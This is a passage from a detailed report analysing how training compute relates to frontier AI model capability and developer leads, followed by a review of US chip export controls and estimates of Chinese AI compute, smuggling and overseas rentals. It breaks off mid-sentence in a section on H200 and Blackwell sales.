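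Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to each model. Among the ten major developers, compute explained 45%.

Compute explains far more of the rise in the best score. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30% in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 85% in 2025, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. GPT-4.5 scored lower than expected for its compute, which subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

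A developer's skill matters more for small models. The training compute that major developers needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, with shared progress and developers' own methods contributing about equally. Microsoft and Nvidia, whose models in the data included many small ones, used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold, despite its reputation for efficiency. Some of this apparent skill may reflect other developers' compute, since a distilled model looks efficient when the formula leaves out the compute used for the larger model it learned from.

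The published coefficients imply that the five frontier developers have advantages over small developers ranging from 5-fold for Meta to 13-fold for xAI. These estimates differ by less than a factor of three, and the margins of error for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so wide that none of the three is clearly better than a small developer. The study gives good evidence that companies differ in skill, but it can't rank the five frontier developers.

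### A 5,000-fold gap and a threefold gap

By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. With a gap that large, compute would outweigh other differences in almost any comparison. OpenAI had only 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, so other differences between those two are much more likely to determine which has the stronger model.

Those other differences can be large even within one company. After allowing for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues find that a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If two equally skilled developers each trained one model, and their results varied independently by that much, the developer with three times the compute would have the better model about 70% of the time. With ten times the compute, it would have the better model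 about 87% of the time.

These odds probably understate the value of compute, because the 41-fold spread includes small and specialised models. The spread seems narrower among similar large models. In September 2025 DeepSeek and Zhipu AI released V3.2-Exp and GLM-4.6 a day apart. Epoch AI estimates that each took a little over 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and scores them at 145 and 141 on the ECI. Doubling the compute would add about four points, the same as the gap between them. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B leads OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released 11 days apart from it and trained with nearly equal compute, by a similar margin. If differences of this size are typical, a developer with three times the compute of another would have the more capable model about nine times in ten. Two hand-picked pairs can't establish that they are typical, but the true figure is probably between this estimate and the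 earlier one.

The study's most serious omission is ten reasoning models, which Mertens and colleagues left out because they lacked data on the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, the frontier depends less on training compute, though compute still matters most. The study's best model, GPT-4.5, was therefore not the best available. It has an ECI score of 138 in Epoch AI's September 2026 data, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, scored 143. In the same data, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Developers got much of that gain from a new method, although the method uses a lot of compute.

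The compute figures for closed models are also doubtful, since they come from one website's estimates. The study puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for the later Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much as Grok 4, compute's contribution to the rise in the best score would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, and GPT-4.5 would look less inefficient. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without that website's figures, which left DeepSeek's V3 as the best model at the end of the period. Compute was again the largest contributor, at 1.5. But the four published contributions sum to only 1.2, and the two models' scores imply a rise of 1.8, so the exact split is unreliable.

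Compute and shared progress are also hard to separate if, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, some methods help only at large scale. Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting the effect of compute change over time. The estimated effect rose from 0.64 to 0.80, which is consistent with the argument, but the increase was well within the margin of error.

The MIT study's estimate of shared progress is a 7.5-fold gain between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, which works out to about 3.4-fold a year. This is similar to three other estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which range from just under threefold to fourfold. But in the MIT study, all of the gain came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. This may be partly because developers were by then putting their best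 ideas into reasoning models, which the study excludes.

Finally, the equation measures only association. Investors give more money to developers with good methods, who then buy more compute, so some of the capability attributed to compute may come from those methods.

### Ranking developers by compute and by capability

If compute alone determined capability, the five frontier developers' ECI scores would differ by less than seven points. This assumes that every developer turns compute into capability equally well, gaining 0.6 points for each 10% more compute. The table compares the expected gaps with the actual gaps between the best models each developer had released by the end of June 2026. Epoch AI re-estimates all scores as it adds data, so the scores here differ slightly from the spring figures given earlier.

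| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (H100e) | Best model by June 2026 | ECI | Expected gap from OpenAI | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | −0.6 | −7.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Muse Spark | 152.6 | −3.5 | −9.1 |
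| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | −6.6 | −9.6 |

The two rankings are the same except that Anthropic moves from third to first. Compute explains the sizes of the gaps between developers less well. DeepMind and Meta each trailed OpenAI by about six points more than their compute would suggest, which is roughly five months of progress.

Meta's laboratory is the clearest case of a developer with abundant compute that does not lead in capability. It had about a million H100e, but its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored six points below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. The laboratory was new, and Epoch AI notes that Meta prioritized frontier AI only in late 2025, so much of the compute may have arrived too late to help. However, Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, was still seven points behind the leader.

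DeepMind's result is harder to interpret. The estimate of its compute is very uncertain, and its best-scoring model in August was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 157 and belongs to Google's line of smaller models. A developer that releases mainly small, cheap models may have stronger ones it could release.

Some developers with far less compute did almost as well. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 on Epoch AI's index, level with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156, about the same as SpaceXAI's latest model and slightly above Meta's. At the end of 2025, all Chinese companies together owned only about as much compute as Meta's laboratory used, although they also rented some abroad. Epoch AI still ranks no Chinese model at the very top and puts their average lag at seven months. The index may also overestimate some of these models, because Epoch AI warns that developers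 can optimise for particular tests.

Which developer leads can also depend on how capability is measured. SemiAnalysis considered Anthropic's Claude Opus better for coding than OpenAI's models from November 2025 until GPT-5.5 came out the following April, although Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI led the ECI for most of those months, so a ranking by general capability would not have shown Anthropic's strength in coding, the work its customers paid for most.

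The split remained in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to a finding on Epoch AI's page of Jaeho Lee's work. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Anthropic had rented much more compute by then, so this result is weaker evidence that a developer can lead with less of it.

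### How long a lead lasts

From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models in turn took first place on the ECI, and half of them held it for about seven weeks or less. The longest lead in that period was o1's, at 98 days, compared with 352 days for GPT-4 just before it. This turnover makes competition between developers look more open than it is, because Epoch AI counts models, and a developer's new model often displaces its own earlier one.

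The September data also list 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4, only nine of which took it from another company. OpenAI led for 80% of the days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic for 15% and DeepMind for 5%. OpenAI, which had the most compute at the end of 2025, was therefore usually ahead, though it had also started ahead. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of lead between companies. Its count is undated and its scores don't match the September ones, so it may include later models.

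Many of the changes in the lead were too small to be sure of. The frontier rises by 14 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks, while the margin of error on a leading model's score is around three points either way. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro 0.3 points above Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, but scored Fable 5 higher by 0.8 points in September. Epoch AI says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

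Release dates alone can also change which laboratory is in the lead. Suppose one laboratory is always four weeks behind another, and each releases a model every 12 weeks. If the follower releases six weeks after the leader, its new model is two weeks more advanced than the leader's latest public one, and remains the best public model until the leader's next release six weeks later. The follower is then publicly ahead half the time, although it never has the better model internally. Frequent changes at the top therefore show that the leaders are within a few weeks or months of each other, but not that they are equal.

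OpenAI's o3 shows how much the length of a lead can depend on whether models are dated by announcement or release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. In between, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held first place for 16 days. If the o3 that OpenAI announced was already better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI had the best model continuously for 14 months, from September 2024 to November 2025. But the released version may have been stronger than the announced one, so the true lead could have been shorter.

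FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI, says developers now release models every two to six weeks and openly hold back stronger ones for internal use. The public ranking can therefore be wrong about which developer is ahead and for how long.

### Research compute and customer compute

A developer's total compute is a poor guide to its research effort because serving customers takes so much of it. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving in 2025. Epoch AI reports that research took a larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took about 10% of research compute in 2025, as they had in 2024, they accounted for about 5% of the total. Scaling laws describe only this training compute, and two developers with equal total compute could easily differ severalfold in how much they use to train a model.

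At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of compute spending that went to training, research and internal use rose. Tom's Hardware estimates from the company's filing that this share was at least 52% in the first half of 2025 and at least 66% in the first half of 2026, when the compute bill was $8.95 billion. Serving paying customers took 27% of that bill, and serving free users took the rest.

If 66% of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 was used for research, that was about 785,000 H100e, compared with around 870,000 for OpenAI. On that basis, Anthropic had about 90% of OpenAI's research compute but only 68% of its total compute, and the expected gap on the ECI shrinks from 2.4 points to less than one. The comparison is rough because it combines chip counts from one date with spending shares from the next six months, and because "internal use" includes employees running Claude for work other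 than research. OpenAI's split may also have changed in 2026.

Anthropic gives up sales to do this much research. The company says its customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could have earned revenue from the chips it used for experiments. It could afford to lose those sales because its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A developer with less profitable customers would need more compute, or more money from investors, to do the same amount of research.

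The split does not help to explain DeepMind's seven-point deficit, since DeepMind may have had more research compute than OpenAI.

Developers can also waste research compute. Latent Space's *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, an interview with the investor Anjney Midha, says xAI could be using less than 10% of its chips' peak speed for useful calculation. At 10%, SpaceXAI's 615,000 H100e would do only as much useful work as about 154,000 running at 40%. This fourfold loss would hold SpaceXAI back more than its 2.8-fold disadvantage in chips. But Midha has invested in Anthropic, a rival, and SpaceXAI has not published its own figure.

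## What export controls restrict

A Chinese developer that can afford Nvidia's fastest chips may still be unable to buy them, because US law requires a licence to export them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licence applications. It reviews some applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which makes approval unlikely.

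Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the chip, its destination, the buyer's headquarters and the planned use. Before November 2026, the most advanced chips needed a licence for export to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one for any other destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid the rule by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in Norway. Sheppard's *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026) counts 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. "Listed countries" below means these 22 and Macau.

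Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. The US controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. TSMC, the main manufacturer, depends on American machines and design software. The rule can also cover Chinese chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend processors risked violating US controls. The controls still apply after a chip is first sold, so a later buyer may need a licence to ship it to another country or transfer it to someone else in the same country.

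### How the rules measure a chip

BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, so its TPP is the same. Similarly, in the official note that Gomsa (2026) reproduces, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Manufacturers often advertise a faster speed for data containing many zeros, but BIS uses the ordinary speed.

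One million TPP equals about 63 H100s. TPP and H100-equivalents can differ for newer chips that score highest at bit lengths other than eight. Both measures ignore memory, so the H200, which has more and faster memory than the H100, has the same TPP.

### From the first controls to H200 sales

The October 2022 rule was meant to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and its ability to make them. It covered chips that combined a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its restricted chips that had slower connections but calculated just as fast.

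BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls that November, with the stated aim of further restricting technology that could modernise China's military. It dropped the connection test, added a measure of performance per unit of chip area, and introduced the licence requirement based on where a buyer is headquartered. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was about 15% of an H100's. The H20 had fast memory, which matters more for running models than for training them, so it was more useful to Chinese companies than its TPP suggested. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies could apparently rent chips abroad that they could not buy.

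The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to control the spread of compute worldwide. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), it aimed to spread AI to users who posed no security concern while keeping advanced technology from strategic competitors. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies could receive unlimited chips, unless the buyer had a parent in a listed country. Applications for listed countries faced a presumption of denial. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per customer a year needed no licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

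Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took another 18 months. This left some exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. In May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that the headquarters requirement still applied because it predated the rule.

US policy on chip sales to China changed several times in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which stopped sales. It reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 in return for a 25% share.

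In January 2026, BIS issued the H200 rule, which moved license applications for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if a chip had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919, fall within these limits. Nvidia's B200 exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000.

Pillsbury lists the other conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips. The buyer must physically secure the chips and screen remote users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States, so a seller that has supplied 1 million H200s to American users can send at most 500,000 to China and Macau.

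The easier review covers only chips shipped from the United States for use in China or Macau. Under the rule (Federal Register, 2026), shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, as do shipments to Chinese companies' sites outside China and Macau. Alibaba could therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Hangzhou than for the same chips in Malaysia.

### The 12-million-TPP threshold

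BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is the main US rule on rented compute. It took effect on November 19, 2026 as an "interim final rule", which means that BIS put it into force before considering public comments, which are open until January 19, 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

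An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips or servers if it knows they will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies from listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. Sheppard calculates that 334 B200s or 223 of the newer B300s would too. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders was more than twice as large, but it applied to each customer's yearly shipments, not to the compute a data centre rents out.

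At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 2,300 times as much compute as the new threshold allows. A smaller developer could still do useful work within the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Running at 20 to 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s would finish that training in 11 to 22 weeks. The same chips would need at least 26 years for the 5 × 10²⁶ operations estimated for Grok 4. TPP measures speed, so a customer that stays below the threshold can keep its chips running indefinitely.

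Two law firms differ on whose compute counts toward the threshold. WilmerHale describes it as covering the combined access of all companies from listed countries at a data centre, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as applying to a single company. If three unrelated Chinese customers each rented 300 H100s at the same data centre, their combined 14.2 million TPP would need a licence under the first reading but not the second.

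An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several connected sites, because the rule counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites that share work as one system over a physical or digital network. Unconnected sites count separately, but training one large model across them would be difficult.

BIS also says that a 2023 requirement already covered some rentals. It restricts exports "for an entity" from a listed country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS now reads this phrase to include data centres where such an entity uses more than half of the compute. The two tests apply to different cases, as the table shows for data centres outside the United States whose only customer from a listed country is one Chinese company.

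| H100s in the data centre | H100s the Chinese company uses | Share of compute | TPP | Licence required under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 6.3 million | Neither test |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | 2023 rule |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 15.8 million | 2026 rule |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% | 23.7 million | Both |

BIS says the 2023 rule always had this meaning and asks companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says BIS's claims about past rentals are open to challenge.

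### Checking customers and their owners

A chip seller must now find out who uses its customer's data centre. It has to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, so a seller that didn't ask can't use ignorance as a defence.

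Holland & Knight notes that the rule can apply when a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. On that reading, an American developer that serves its models from a data centre abroad may also have to check who owns its business customers. WilmerHale finds no exception for overseas data centres that American companies run.

A data centre operator may need a licence even if it imported its chips legally. Suppose it installs 10,000 H100s for European customers and a year later rents 1,000 to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs approval. Operators that were already over the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban these rentals outright. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New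 US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90-day period, and warns that operators' contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need.

BIS may not have the legal authority for all of this. It had long advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, and WilmerHale takes that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The bill has not passed. A court might uphold the limits on new chip shipments, which resemble older controls, but reject the limits on services from chips already abroad.

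### What the rule exempts

Companies from listed countries can still rent large amounts of compute for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and posts. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, and the compute must serve no other purpose. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. Because the same chips can run both kinds of system, the exemption relies on someone checking what the customer runs.

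The new control also does not cover data centres in the United States. Sheppard points out that installing a chip there involves no export, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting the chip. The company would be operating under American jurisdiction, where the government could more easily investigate it or cut it off.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, whatever the chips are for. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports monthly to BIS. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian cloud company needs one. Holland & Knight adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also require a licence, except for preapproved companies.

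The rule formally ends most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country allocations and controls on model weights, but keeps its worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule. Without this version, BIS would have a weaker claim to jurisdiction over Taiwanese chips in Malaysian data centres.

### Chipmaking equipment, memory and foundries

Other controls make it harder for Chinese companies to produce their own AI chips. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), the October 2022 rule limited the development and production of chipmaking equipment and certain chips in China. BIS revised the equipment controls a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that this rule created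 eight new control categories for memory, equipment and related technology, revised eight others and extended US law to more goods made abroad. A Chinese company that can make its own logic chips may still lack the memory needed to turn them into competitive AI chips.

A Chinese designer could also send its chip designs to a foreign factory, or foundry. In 2024 investigators found logic made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei was already under sanctions. In response, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or the designer has an accepted status. The November 2026 rule leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome this presumption. This change also affects countries friendly to the United States, such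 as Israel, whose designers can't get "authorized" status and, according to Holland & Knight, will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually.

### China's limits on buying American chips

A US licence does not guarantee a sale, because the Chinese government also restricts purchases. In July 2025, soon after the United States agreed to allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Later that year Chinese authorities reportedly barred foreign AI chips from new state-funded data centres. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials were reportedly blocking H200s, before the government approved some purchases with conditions.

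These limits help Huawei and other Chinese chip designers by reserving customers for them. They also deny Chinese AI developers some of the best chips they could legally buy, so the Chinese government has to weigh the two industries' interests. Approving purchases company by company lets the leading developers get these chips while keeping most demand for Chinese suppliers. This approach also makes the effect of US rules harder to judge, since either government's decisions could cause a fall in American chip sales to China.

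### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a major buyer of Nvidia chips. US officials began investigating it in 2024 over possible export violations, according to a government statement described in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and Nvidia stopped selling to it the following month. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

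On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything that US export controls cover, and applications face a presumption of denial. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than proof that it occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

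One of the other six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent money to Megaspeed through a Malaysian company. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that Alibaba calls the listing a mistake and plans to challenge it. The connection shows why BIS wants sellers to look beyond a customer's address, but the loan does not prove that Alibaba controlled Megaspeed or received its chips.

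The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It can keep the company from getting equipment through other suppliers, but it does not recover chips already delivered.

### Bills before Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control access to chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but WilmerHale reported on November 18 that it had not become law. If the bill became law, the November rule would be easier to defend in court, and a later administration would keep the power even if it withdrew the rule.

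Other proposals would limit the government's freedom to approve sales. In December 2025 Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced a bill that would make the Commerce Department spend 30 months refusing licences for chips more advanced than those China could then buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved in January 2026, would let Congress block individual sales. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones, but Congress left it out of the annual defence act in December 2025.

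Export-control bills could also pass as part of the next defence act. *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* (Pereira, 2026) reports that supporters were trying to attach such bills to the act in late November 2026. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

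## How export controls have changed the distribution of compute and capability

About a tenth of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to China, and the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by around seven months. Export controls are part of the reason for both. But Chinese developers also have less money than American ones, and the Chinese government has turned away some American chips they could have bought. The controls also affect developers outside China, because chips that Chinese companies can't buy are available to them. Within China, the controls hurt some companies more than others.

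### How much compute Chinese companies have

Estimates of Chinese compute range from about 1 million to about 6 million H100 equivalents, mainly because they cover different dates and kinds of access. The lowest is Epoch AI's ownership figure, just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that this figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

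*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up the chips that China has bought legally, smuggled in or made itself, plus those its companies use remotely. In April 2026 the total was 2.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than a third of it rented. Epoch AI's figures fit this total well, since its legal, domestic and smuggled chips add up to about 1.8 million H100e, which leaves roughly a third for rented compute. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI workloads need and arrived at 2.8 million H100e. That method involves more guesswork, and the article appeared a day after the first, so the close match is weak confirmation.

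The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a higher estimate in October 2026. The institute expected Chinese companies to have 4.6 million H100e by the end of the year, including 1 million abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated rented compute at about 1.2 million H100e, or a fifth of the total, which implies around 6 million overall. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative.

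| Source | Date | What it counts | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Chips bought legally or made in China | Just over 1 million |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | All chips in China, plus rented compute | 2.7 million |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | End of 2026 | All chips in China, plus rented compute | 4.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | November 2026 | All chips in China, plus rented compute | About 6 million |

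Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. By location, the United States therefore has about seven times as much of this compute as China.

A ratio of 16 to 1 is also widely cited, for example in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. It can't describe total stocks if the other estimates are roughly right. Sixteen times 4.6 million is about 74 million H100e, but the world probably had only around 50 million by late 2026, assuming the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 grew 2.6-fold. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes the ratio as an advantage in training compute, which would make more sense.

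### Huawei's output

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes far fewer than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's. The Institute for Progress estimates Huawei's output at 1 to 2% of all US production. Feith, who argues for strict controls, quotes the underlying figures as 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei and 6.89 million for the United States.

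Huawei's chips are also slower than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 delivers about half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei can partly make up for this by connecting more chips, but each one needs memory, which is the main limit on Huawei's production. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, even if it made more chips every year. Factory capacity is also tight. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that SMIC, China's top chipmaker, is operating at 98% of capacity.

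Huawei obtained some of its compute because the controls failed. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), it used a proxy company to get about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, from TSMC. RAND estimates that they are equivalent in computing power to around 1 million H100s. Huawei probably hadn't turned all of them into working chips by the end of 2025, because Epoch AI's total for China was barely more than 1 million H100 equivalents and included the Nvidia chips China had bought legally.

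Large training runs need many chips in one place, and China's domestic sites are still small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines evidence on chips leaving legal supply chains with evidence on their sale inside China.

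Evidence of diversion comes from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted or missing. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company, though they explicitly claim that only $510 million reached China. The other case is Megaspeed, whose figure is the difference between the 136,000 or more processors it imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI discounts these claims because some may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales up the result by assuming that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, though the true rate could be anywhere from a tenth to well over half. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

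Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. In 2024 there were probably between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling from a few hundred to 12,000 chips. After an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, the median estimate is 700,000 chips. Averaging the two methods gives a narrower range than either gives alone. The narrower range is reasonable if the methods' errors are unrelated, but both use some of the same cases, so their errors may be related.

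An earlier ChinaTalk study gave a somewhat lower estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mislabelled or rerouted shipments could produce such a gap without any smuggling.

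### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies could openly rent compute abroad before November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips (about 34,000 H100e) through a Japanese cloud company. It also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, where Chinese customers often sign contracts for five to seven years.

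Estimates of the rented share range from a fifth (ChinaTalk) to about 30% (the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research). Rented compute matters more for training than its overall share would indicate, because it sits in larger clusters. ChinaTalk considers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips suitable for frontier training, and estimates that a third of the compute in those clusters is rented.

According to ChinaTalk, three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor account for 94% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks at foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100 equivalents between January and October 2026. ChinaTalk infers that their tenants are probably Chinese, but can't confirm it.

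*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, from May 2026, notes that researchers know fairly well how many chips China makes and buys, but not how much computing power it rents from American clouds. At the time, US licences reportedly limited each Chinese customer to buying 75,000 H200s, but the same customer could rent any number of faster chips.

### What H200 or Blackwell sales would change

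Legal sales of better chips could add more to Chinese compute than smuggling has. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best Nvidia chip available in the United States, the B300, with the best one Nvidia could export to China, using total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the export rules.

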